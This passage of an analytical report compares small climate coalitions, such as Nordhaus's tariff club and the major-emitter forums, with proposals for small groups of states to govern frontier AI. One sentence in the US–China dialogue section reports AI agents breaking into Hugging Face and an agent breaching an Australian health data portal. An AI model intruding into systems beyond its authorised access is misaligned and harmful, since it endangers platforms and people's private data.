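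The researchers tried nine sets of founders: China, the United States and the EU each alone, every combination of those three, the BASIC countries, and BASIC plus Russia.

A simplified calculation shows why reluctant countries need an extra incentive. Suppose that each country contributes to the avoided damage in proportion to its emissions and benefits in proportion to its GDP. A country with a share e of world emissions then gains, as a percentage of its own GDP,

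3e − 1

from its own participation. A country with 2 percent of emissions gains 0.06 percent of GDP and pays 1 percent, so the club must offer it something worth at least 0.94 percent. A country breaks even on its own only if it produces a third of world emissions. China, with 33 percent of fossil CO2 in 2024, would be almost exactly at that point.

| Incentive for reluctant countries | Result in the simulation |
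|---|---|
| Members promise deeper cuts if others join | Usually fails, but the United States and the EU together can bring in China |
| Members share an exclusive benefit as large as the estimated gains from a US–EU trade deal | The club covers one third to two thirds of emissions, unless China starts it alone |
| Members combine an exclusive benefit with promises of deeper cuts | The club covers around 80 percent of emissions in many cases |
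| The United States or the EU pays others to join | The club covers more than half of emissions, for $60 billion to $70 billion a year |

The simulation partly supports Naím's focus on large emitters. When the researchers made all countries alike, the results became far less optimistic. This may be because a country with one two-hundredth of world emissions gains almost nothing from its own cuts, as calculated above. Having emissions concentrated in a few countries therefore helps cooperation, but in the model it is rarely enough without a further incentive.

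Membership became universal only under assumptions that the researchers consider rather unrealistic. In one version, the trade benefit had to be about 50 percent larger than the estimated gains from the US–EU deal, which the two sides never concluded. In another, poor countries had to help pay richer ones to join.

The assumption about founders is also demanding. The researchers put the payments at 0.3 to 0.4 percent of American GDP, which implies that the 1 percent contribution came to around $180 billion a year, about 12 times what Mission Innovation's members together spent on clean-energy research in 2015. The model also treats each state as a single decision-maker and leaves out elections, hostile legislatures and industries that lobby against the club. The researchers acknowledge this limitation, which matters a great deal here because changes of government have twice ended American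 participation in the Paris Agreement.

### Nordhaus's tariff

In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed a climate club whose members would put a price on carbon and, as a penalty, charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. Falkner gives Nordhaus's tariff as 2 percent. According to Hovi and colleagues, carbon pricing and tariffs together can produce high participation and large emission cuts in Nordhaus's model.

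The logic is a comparison of two costs. Let c be what a country would pay to meet the club's requirements, b the climate benefit it would get from its own cuts, X its exports to club members and t the tariff. If its exporters bear the whole tariff and cannot sell elsewhere, the country should join when

t × X > c − b

Suppose c is 10 and b is 1, so joining has a net cost of 9. With a tariff of 2 percent, a country that sells 300 to club members loses only 6 by staying out, so it does. If it sells 500 to them, it loses 10 and is better off joining. Each new member increases the exports on which the remaining outsiders must pay the tariff, so a club that contains several large markets can keep growing, while a club of small markets may never get started. The required tariff also rises with the cost of the cuts the club requires.

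A tariff lets members punish a free rider without giving up their own emission cuts, and they collect the revenue. But their consumers may pay higher prices, and the free rider may retaliate. Hovi and colleagues report that the economist Scott Barrett dismissed trade measures because they would hurt the countries that used them. Hovi and colleagues reply that governments sometimes accept losses from sanctions when they think the purpose is important enough.

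Nordhaus assumes that a tariff club's rules exist before countries decide whether to join. His model can therefore show that such a club would hold together, but not how governments would found one. Hovi and colleagues consider it an open question whether a few founding members could attract others by threatening tariffs.

### Incentives that the forums lacked

No forum of major emitters had incentives like those in the models. Countries lost no market access or money by staying out of the MEF, and neither the G20's subsidy pledge nor the 2014 American and Chinese targets carried penalties.

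Unger found no climate club that used tariffs as of 2026. The EU has a carbon charge on some imports, but she classifies it as domestic policy. The Climate Club that the German government and the G7 started in 2022 grew to 46 members, partly because Germany sought out developing countries to make it more representative.

The EU and the United States made the closest attempt at a climate club in negotiations from 2021 to 2024. They discussed a common definition of clean steel and a tax on steel imports whose emissions exceeded a threshold. They did not complete the deal, although they were allies and it covered only steel and aluminium. American negotiators also wanted to keep China out, whereas a club like the one Hovi and colleagues describe in their model would try to attract it.

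The forums' poor results do not refute the models, since none of the forums tested them. The lack of a test is still informative, because governments have known about these incentives for years and have repeatedly chosen arrangements without them. Falkner and colleagues argue that the most demanding type of club is also the least feasible, because large powers tend to reject binding rules and sanctions. They regard the MEF as a different type of club, one that helps powerful countries bargain. Such a club is easy to set up but usually agrees only to what its least ambitious members will accept.

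### Different standards of success

Researchers disagree about the results partly because they define success differently. Andresen judged the groups mainly by emission cuts. American negotiators credited the MEF with agreements that governments later reached elsewhere, and Unger and Thielges also counted trust and awareness. The MEF may have failed to cut emissions but succeeded by the other standards, so Andresen and the negotiators could both be right.

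Emission cuts are the most important standard but the hardest to apply because, as with Mission Innovation's research budgets, nobody can observe what would have happened without the group. Comparing members with non-members does not solve this problem, as the methane pledge showed. The Powering Past Coal Alliance would look very successful in such a comparison because many of its members had little or no coal power to begin with.

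A group's work can also have effects in other forums. Unger and Thielges report that the Climate and Clean Air Coalition helped countries such as Nigeria include short-lived pollutants in their national climate pledges. The coalition, the Global Methane Pledge and the Paris Agreement could each deserve some credit for Nigeria's methane regulations, so crediting the resulting cuts to each and adding them up would count the same cuts several times. But counting only what each group adopted in its own name would miss any help that the MEF gave to the Kigali Amendment.

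Trust is easier to ask about, but members and secretariats have an interest in describing their own group as useful. Trust also matters only if governments later do something they would otherwise have refused. Unger and Thielges acknowledge that their criteria cannot show whether the policies a group supports reduce emissions.

Unger asks whether researchers should count a club's emission cuts from its launch or judge it against its own objectives. A training programme may lead to cuts a decade later, while a club with modest objectives can meet them without doing much for the climate. She recommends case studies that follow a club from its founding through to what members do at home. Researchers could also use such studies to make the before-and-after comparison of governments' positions that is missing for the MEF.

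### Conditions for success

The studies largely agree on what makes success more likely. The condition with the broadest support is that members already have similar interests. Falkner considers this more important than the number of participants, and Unger and Thielges found conflicting interests in groups of every size. A group chosen by emissions is unlikely to meet this condition, because large emitters include both countries that sell oil and countries that want to stop using it.

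Members must also gain something from taking part that outsiders do not get. GATT met this condition, as do both of the more hopeful models. The Kigali Amendment, which bans trade with outsiders, comes closer to meeting it than any of the emissions deals. But the amendment is part of a nearly universal treaty, so it is not evidence that the group has to be small.

A club also needs a founder that has enough economic weight and is willing to start it. In the simulation, the United States or the EU could pay for a large club on its own, but a small country could not. Unger and Thielges observed that progress in real groups often depended on a few active members. The Asia-Pacific Partnership had powerful founders, but Falkner points out that several of their governments doubted the need for urgent action. If a group depends on one powerful country, that country's next election could also weaken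 it.

Falkner adds that a group needs a reliable way to check what members do. Most existing groups have none, and large powers have usually resisted strict monitoring of their environmental policies. A narrow subject can make the task easier. According to Unger, real clubs have done best when they focused on one industry, technology or pollutant that the UN talks had neglected.

Researchers agree less on how open a group should be. New members bring more emissions under the agreement, and some instruments, such as carbon markets, work better as they grow. But members of the Climate and Clean Air Coalition reported that agreeing on common objectives became harder as more countries joined. Unger cites a proposal by Huseby and colleagues (2024) to admit any country that pays a membership fee. The fee would keep out countries unwilling to contribute, but it could also keep out a large emitter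 that the group needs.

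## What the climate record suggests for small AI coalitions

The case for governing artificial intelligence (AI) through a small group of states rests on much the same reasoning as Naím's essay. A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Training and running these models requires large amounts of compute (chips and data-centre capacity), which few countries make or host. In principle, a handful of governments could therefore control most of the relevant capacity.

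### Proposals for small groups

StateUp's *Tech minilateralism* applies Naím's definition to the growing number of small coalitions on technology. Proposals for frontier AI more often start from the balance of power. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than humans. The two would be the first members of a governing council, which could later admit other states with leverage over AI development. The paper favours few parties because a small group can respond faster. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) also starts with powerful states and an initial coalition, but it calls for inclusive membership, partly because a global moratorium on other advanced AI projects would fail without that. This is close to Naím's idea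 of a small deal that outsiders can join.

Other authors concentrate on how to make outsiders join. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes a plan by Trager and colleagues for an international organisation that would certify whether states meet common AI standards. To earn certification, a state would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) discusses a similar "club approach", in which the United States and its allies would export the most advanced chips only to countries that oversee how compute is used. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) likewise proposes barring states without certified regulation from importing advanced chips. These plans resemble Nordhaus's climate club, but *Governing Through the Cloud* cites the Financial Action Task Force,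 which sets international standards against money laundering, as its precedent.

Some authors want small groups that include neither of the two leading powers. In *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, Liu (2026) argues that middle powers can gain influence through partnerships built on complementary strengths. Such a group would be a coalition of the willing and would have little of the world's frontier AI capacity.

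*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) finds the same conflict between immediate economic interests and collective safety in AI as in climate policy. It suggests that joint research on AI safety could play the part that scientific cooperation played in climate agreements, but warns that AI moves faster, involves more diverse actors and affects competition sooner. The paper compares AI with climate governance as a whole, and the verdicts below extend that comparison to small groups of major emitters. They are inferences from the climate record, not the paper's findings.

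| Feature | What the climate groups showed | How frontier AI differs | Effect on the lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration of capacity | High coverage did not produce agreement, and fixed lists aged | More concentrated and faster to change | Stronger |
| Benefits that members can withhold | The forums had almost none | Members could withhold chips and some models | Weaker |
| Gains from agreement | Each member wanted the others to pay | The leaders also want to stay ahead of each other | Partly inapplicable |
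| Checking compliance | Large powers resisted outside checks | What a data centre is doing is harder to see than what a power station burns | Stronger |
| Private ownership | Governments promised more than they could deliver at home | A few companies hold most of the capacity, often under little regulation | Stronger for now |
| Military rivalry | A dispute over Taiwan stopped the talks | AI is itself a military technology | Stronger |

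### Concentration and coverage

Installed compute is more concentrated than emissions. In a 2025 dataset of large AI computing clusters from the research institute Epoch AI, the United States had about three quarters of the computing power and China about 15 percent. These shares are rough because the dataset covered only a minority of the world's compute. The same two countries produced 45 percent of the world's fossil CO2 in 2024.

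Naím's criterion of "impact" is as ambiguous for AI as it was for trade and HIV/AIDS, because different measures of impact select different countries. American companies design most advanced AI chips, but factories in Taiwan make most of them, using machines that only one Dutch company can supply. A group chosen by installed compute could leave out both Taiwan and the Netherlands, although either could slow the growth of computing capacity everywhere else.

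How much coverage is enough depends on the danger. Partial coverage can reduce the risk of some accidents, much as it reduces emissions. Suppose five companies each have an independent 10 percent chance of causing a serious accident in a given year. The chance of at least one accident is then about 41 percent. If four companies take precautions that lower their own risk to 1 percent each, the overall chance falls to about 14 percent, and if the fifth does the same, it falls to about 5 percent. A partial coalition is well worth having in this case. Other dangers depend on the least careful developer. If four companies hold back models that can carry out cyberattacks but the fifth publishes one for anyone to download, the restraint of the four does little more than delay access to that capability.

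Membership would also need more frequent review than in climate policy, where China's share of emissions took 34 years to triple. Power stations run for decades, but newer AI chips overtake older ones within a few years, and a company can rent computing capacity abroad almost at once. WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms* reports that Chinese companies trained models this way on advanced American chips in Southeast Asian data centres, and Washington tightened its rules in response. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

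### Chips as a club benefit

Chips look like a good candidate for the club benefit that the climate forums lacked. Their value as an incentive depends on how easily an outsider can replace them. Let a be what the members' chips are worth to a country, r the share of that value it could get elsewhere, and n the net cost of following the group's rules. The country should join when

(1 − r) × a > n

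Suppose a is 10 and n is 4. If the country can replace 30 percent of the value with its own chips, rented capacity or smuggling, it loses 7 by staying out, which is more than n, so it joins. If it can replace 70 percent, it loses only 3, so it stays out.

China is trying to raise its r. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in November 2026 that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it can buy under licence, because it wanted to build its own chip industry (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind, which would keep r low for a while. The threat should work better on smaller countries that buy chips and have no prospect of making their own.

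A club benefit also has to be available to countries that comply, because a country that expects to be refused either way has no reason to follow the rules. American chip controls on China are meant to preserve the American lead, and Washington has not publicly named any safety rules that China could accept in return for better chips. Donald Trump said after his November meeting with Xi Jinping that he wanted to sell China only older chips and could accept selling none, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

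Withholding chips hurts the seller too, just as trade sanctions in climate clubs hurt the countries that impose them. *Governing Through the Cloud* warns that the club approach could harm the American semiconductor industry and weaken the country's technological leadership. Access to models is an even less secure benefit of membership, because anyone can copy a model once its developer has published it.

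### Racing instead of free riding

Smaller states could free ride on AI safety much as they can on emission cuts, but each leading state would be tempted to pull ahead if the other slowed down.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) estimates when two rivals would keep an agreement not to race. It assumes that each values winning the race about 1.5 times as much as the existing balance of power, and that breaking the agreement first gives a state at most a 75 percent chance of winning. If both sides also see at least a 10 percent chance that racing ends in catastrophe, they may do better by keeping the agreement.

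A simplified calculation gives nearly the same answer. Let keeping the agreement be worth 1, winning the race V, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe 0. If w is the chance of winning when there is no catastrophe and p the chance of catastrophe, breaking the agreement pays when

(1 − p) × w × V > 1

With the paper's values for V and w, the agreement holds if p is above 11 percent. If a state values winning twice as much as the balance of power, p must exceed 33 percent. If a state values winning 1.5 times as much as the balance of power but expects only even odds of winning, it should keep the agreement even if it sees no danger.

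This calculation depends on what each government believes. In Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump called AI "almost completely good" but acknowledged "some bad elements" (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). Chatham House notes that states disagree radically about how important and strategic AI will be. Two governments with equal amounts of compute can therefore have quite different interests in a deal, just as one of the three equal emitters in the earlier example lost by joining. The calculation also leaves out elections, which ended several of the climate arrangements.

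### Checks that depend on private companies

Analysts can estimate a country's CO2 emissions from the fuel it burns, yet verification was still the main dispute between the United States and China on the last day at Copenhagen. Compliance with an AI agreement would be harder to verify, because satellite images can show a large data centre but not whether its chips are running a search engine or training a prohibited model.

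Companies that rent out compute know more, because they have records of their customers and how much each one uses. *Governing Through the Cloud* therefore proposes that governments use them as intermediaries in regulation, and argues that some international agreement on monitoring will be needed for this to last. The paper on hardware-enabled guarantees proposes building limits into the chips themselves. It warns that an agreement based on checking alone could become unstable if states feared a rival might suddenly switch its chips to forbidden work.

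Both methods need the companies' cooperation or a law that compels it. Barack Obama's 2025 emissions target depended partly on a power-station rule that never took effect, and a government that promises to restrain AI developers without a law to back the promise runs a similar risk. Such a law should be easier to enforce than climate policy, because there are only a few frontier developers but millions of sources of emissions.

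*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that private governance organisations work across borders more readily than governments do, and that the United States will be better able to use rare openings for international cooperation if it first has a working domestic system. The climate record offers some support for putting domestic policy first, but less for leaving standards to industry, as the Asia-Pacific Partnership did with its steel targets.

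### Rivalry within the subject

John Kerry tried to keep climate separate from the other disputes between the United States and China. That approach would not work for AI, because chips are central to the trade dispute and both countries' armed forces are adopting the technology.

This has some advantage, because rivals who fear an accidental war have a reason to talk that climate negotiators lacked. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that American and Chinese defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026 to discuss crisis communications, and that a maritime safety group met in Shanghai later that month. But military talks are as vulnerable to a crisis as climate talks. When China suspended the climate talks in 2022, it also cancelled some military talks.

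### What existing efforts have produced

| Effort | Participants | Results by early December 2026 | Closest climate counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 Hiroshima process | The G7, plus a wider group of supporting countries | Voluntary principles and a code of conduct for developers | Global Methane Pledge |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Ten at its launch | Joint tests of models | Clean Energy Ministerial |
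| US–China dialogue | Two | An incident channel agreed in principle, and an unwritten understanding on military AI | The working group of 2013 |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All 193 UN member states | A first session | None that is close |

The G7 started the Hiroshima AI process in May 2023 and adopted its principles and code of conduct that October. This was fast, but the G7 members are allies, the group does not include China, and the code is voluntary. The G8 likewise agreed on a goal of halving world emissions at L'Aquila, but the next day a forum that included China and India dropped it.

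The process has since attracted more countries. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a voluntary group of states that support its "spirit", and considers such forums relatively open to like-minded outsiders. Supporting the spirit of the process requires even less of a government than signing the methane pledge did, so the growth is little evidence of what developers do. In 2025 the OECD began publishing companies' own accounts of how they follow the code, and about 20 organisations took part in the first round. The G20's subsidy reports give reason to be wary of such self-reporting, because several members simply declared that they had nothing to reform.

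The network of AI safety institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their specialists test the same models and compare methods, which they can do without their governments agreeing on any limits.

The network outlasted the American administration that convened it. Under Trump, the American institute dropped "safety" from its name. The network did the same in late 2025, with Britain as its coordinator. Its survival is consistent with the history of the Clean Energy Ministerial, which also combined technical work with shared hosting. Both are hard to judge by results. For example, the network's joint exercises are not evidence that anyone released a safer model. The network also began without China, the second most important country for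 frontier AI.

### The US–China dialogue since September 2026

The two governments had tried once before. Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. They held no second round before Biden left office, but in November 2024 the two presidents affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

The new talks began within trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry said that the two countries held a first dialogue on AI during their eighth round of trade consultations in September 2026 (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, they agreed to continue the dialogue and to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical. The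 American text replaces "AI" with "SI", for Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and schedules the next exchange by November, rather than in November as in the Chinese text.

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to use the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and to discuss how to keep human judgement in command (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Six days later the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls. China objected, but the presidents met as planned on 19 November, and Xi called for closer communication on AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

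The following day Bessent announced on CNBC that the presidents had agreed that a human should be involved before any major military operation begins. Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", without saying what they would contain. VOA found no mention of the military agreement in any written statement from the talks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

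Press accounts of the Shenzhen meeting report what the leaders said but do not describe a session where officials compared test methods or opened the incident channel. It is therefore unclear whether the exchange due by November took place as Bessent had outlined it, or whether the presidents' conversation replaced it. The presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

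Two months is too short a time to judge. In 2013 the two countries also started with modest technical work, and announced emissions targets 19 months later. So far the AI talks have survived a new round of chip controls, much as the climate talks survived Biden's tariffs in 2024. But the military understanding has the same weakness as the early climate declarations. Nobody has defined a "major" operation or sufficient human involvement, so each side can say it is complying. McGuire said the limited results of the September summit might be close to the most that the relationship could bear for now.

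The incident channel is the most promising part of the agreement because it requires the least from each country. Neither has to give up any capability, and both benefit from knowing whether a cyberattack was deliberate. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its companies to report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to share. He expects the channel to last only if it protects sensitive information.

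A channel between two governments would still leave out other countries that an incident affects. Recently, nearly 700 agents using OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the Australian government says an OpenAI agent breached one of its health data portals. Australia would have no place in a US–China channel, just as the countries most threatened by warming had no place in the final meeting at Copenhagen.

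### The universal track

The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel of 40 experts in August 2025, and limited both to non-military uses. The Dialogue's first session opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026, within weeks of a G7 summit in Évian, France, where leaders met executives of frontier AI companies (Brookings, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide*, 2026).

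The Dialogue includes every country but has no mandate to negotiate binding rules, so a determined objector has little to block, unlike in the UNFCCC. The contest Naím described between small groups and universal talks has hardly begun in AI, because neither kind of forum has tried to divide up binding limits.

A small coalition and a universal forum could complement each other, as the Copenhagen Accord and the Cancún Agreements eventually did. That would require the largest powers to accept the universal forum, and Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The G20 has had similar trouble with US participation. According to the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*, the leaders at Johannesburg in 2025 treated AI mainly as a means of inclusive development, but the United States did not take part.

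The number of forums keeps growing. The Lowy Institute's *The minilateral moment is passing* argues that as small groups overlap, taking part becomes more burdensome and less beneficial, and that the G20 now suffers from the bottlenecks it was supposed to bypass. Broad agendas can be as much of a problem as duplicate forums. Global Partners Digital (2026) found that the international AI summit earlier that year covered virtually every AI topic, which made it difficult to build a coalition around any of them.

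### Objections to the comparison

Nuclear arms control may look like a better precedent, because it too concerns a dangerous technology in the hands of military rivals, and its record is more encouraging for small groups. The United States and the Soviet Union together drafted much of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s, and nearly every state later joined. Their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles provided for on-site inspections and lasted more than 30 years, much longer than any American promise on emissions. Both treaties were binding, and the missile treaty required cuts from both sides, whereas the 2014 climate announcement was neither binding nor reciprocal.

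But governments owned the missiles, could count them and gave up little economic benefit by destroying them. Private companies own most frontier AI, can copy it in minutes and sell it to ordinary businesses. Limiting it would therefore impose costs across the economy, as cutting fossil fuels does. Arms control is probably the better guide to limits on chips or military uses, and climate policy to limits on commercial development. Even good treaties can end. The United States left the missile treaty in 2019, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026.

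The Montreal Protocol is another popular alternative. *The AI Risk Spectrum* attributes its success to scientific consensus on the danger, identifiable substitutes, and economic help that made cooperation attractive to developing countries. A few companies made most of the harmful chemicals, just as a few companies make advanced chips. Trade restrictions also gave countries outside the treaty a reason to join.

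AI does not yet meet the first two conditions. Experts disagree widely about the danger, and nobody sells a safe substitute that does everything a frontier model does. If Falkner's reading of the protocol is right, chip controls might bring the last holdouts into an AI agreement that the United States and China had both accepted, but the protocol is not evidence that such controls could force either country to accept one.

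A more basic difference is that AI has no equivalent of a tonne of CO2, a unit climate negotiators could agree on. Compute is the obvious candidate, but better software lets developers do more with the same chips, so a fixed limit would become looser every year. The lack of a stable unit weakens any direct comparison with the disputes at L'Aquila. It also means technical groups could be more useful for AI than they were for climate, because somebody has to work out what to measure before governments can limit it.

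The climate record may also be too pessimistic a guide to AI, because climate change is slow. No single event forced the major emitters to settle their differences, whereas an AI disaster could suddenly change governments' interests. The G20 is a precedent, since its leaders began meeting only when the financial crisis of 2008 threatened all of them. But a shock can also end cooperation, as the Taiwan crisis did, and an AI incident that looks like an attack could do the same. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) therefore recommends that Washington and Beijing start talking regularly before the first AI crisis happens.

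Finally, some researchers object to treating AI as a matter for the United States and China alone. The Bennett School's *AIxGeo Plural Pragmatism Report* (2026) analysed 327 policy documents from the G20, the African Union and two Asian and Pacific groupings, and concluded that the idea of a race between the two countries misrepresents international AI policy. But these documents are evidence of what governments say they want, not of who could build or stop a dangerous model. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) accepts that middle powers cannot match the two leaders across the whole industry, and recommends that they keep enough capacity of their own to have a choice.

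Climate coalitions of this kind, such as the Powering Past Coal Alliance, mostly attracted countries that had little to give up. A middle-power group on AI could do better if it included countries that supply essential chips or equipment, which would give it leverage that small emitters never had. But those countries depend on the United States for technology or defence, so using that leverage against American wishes would be risky.
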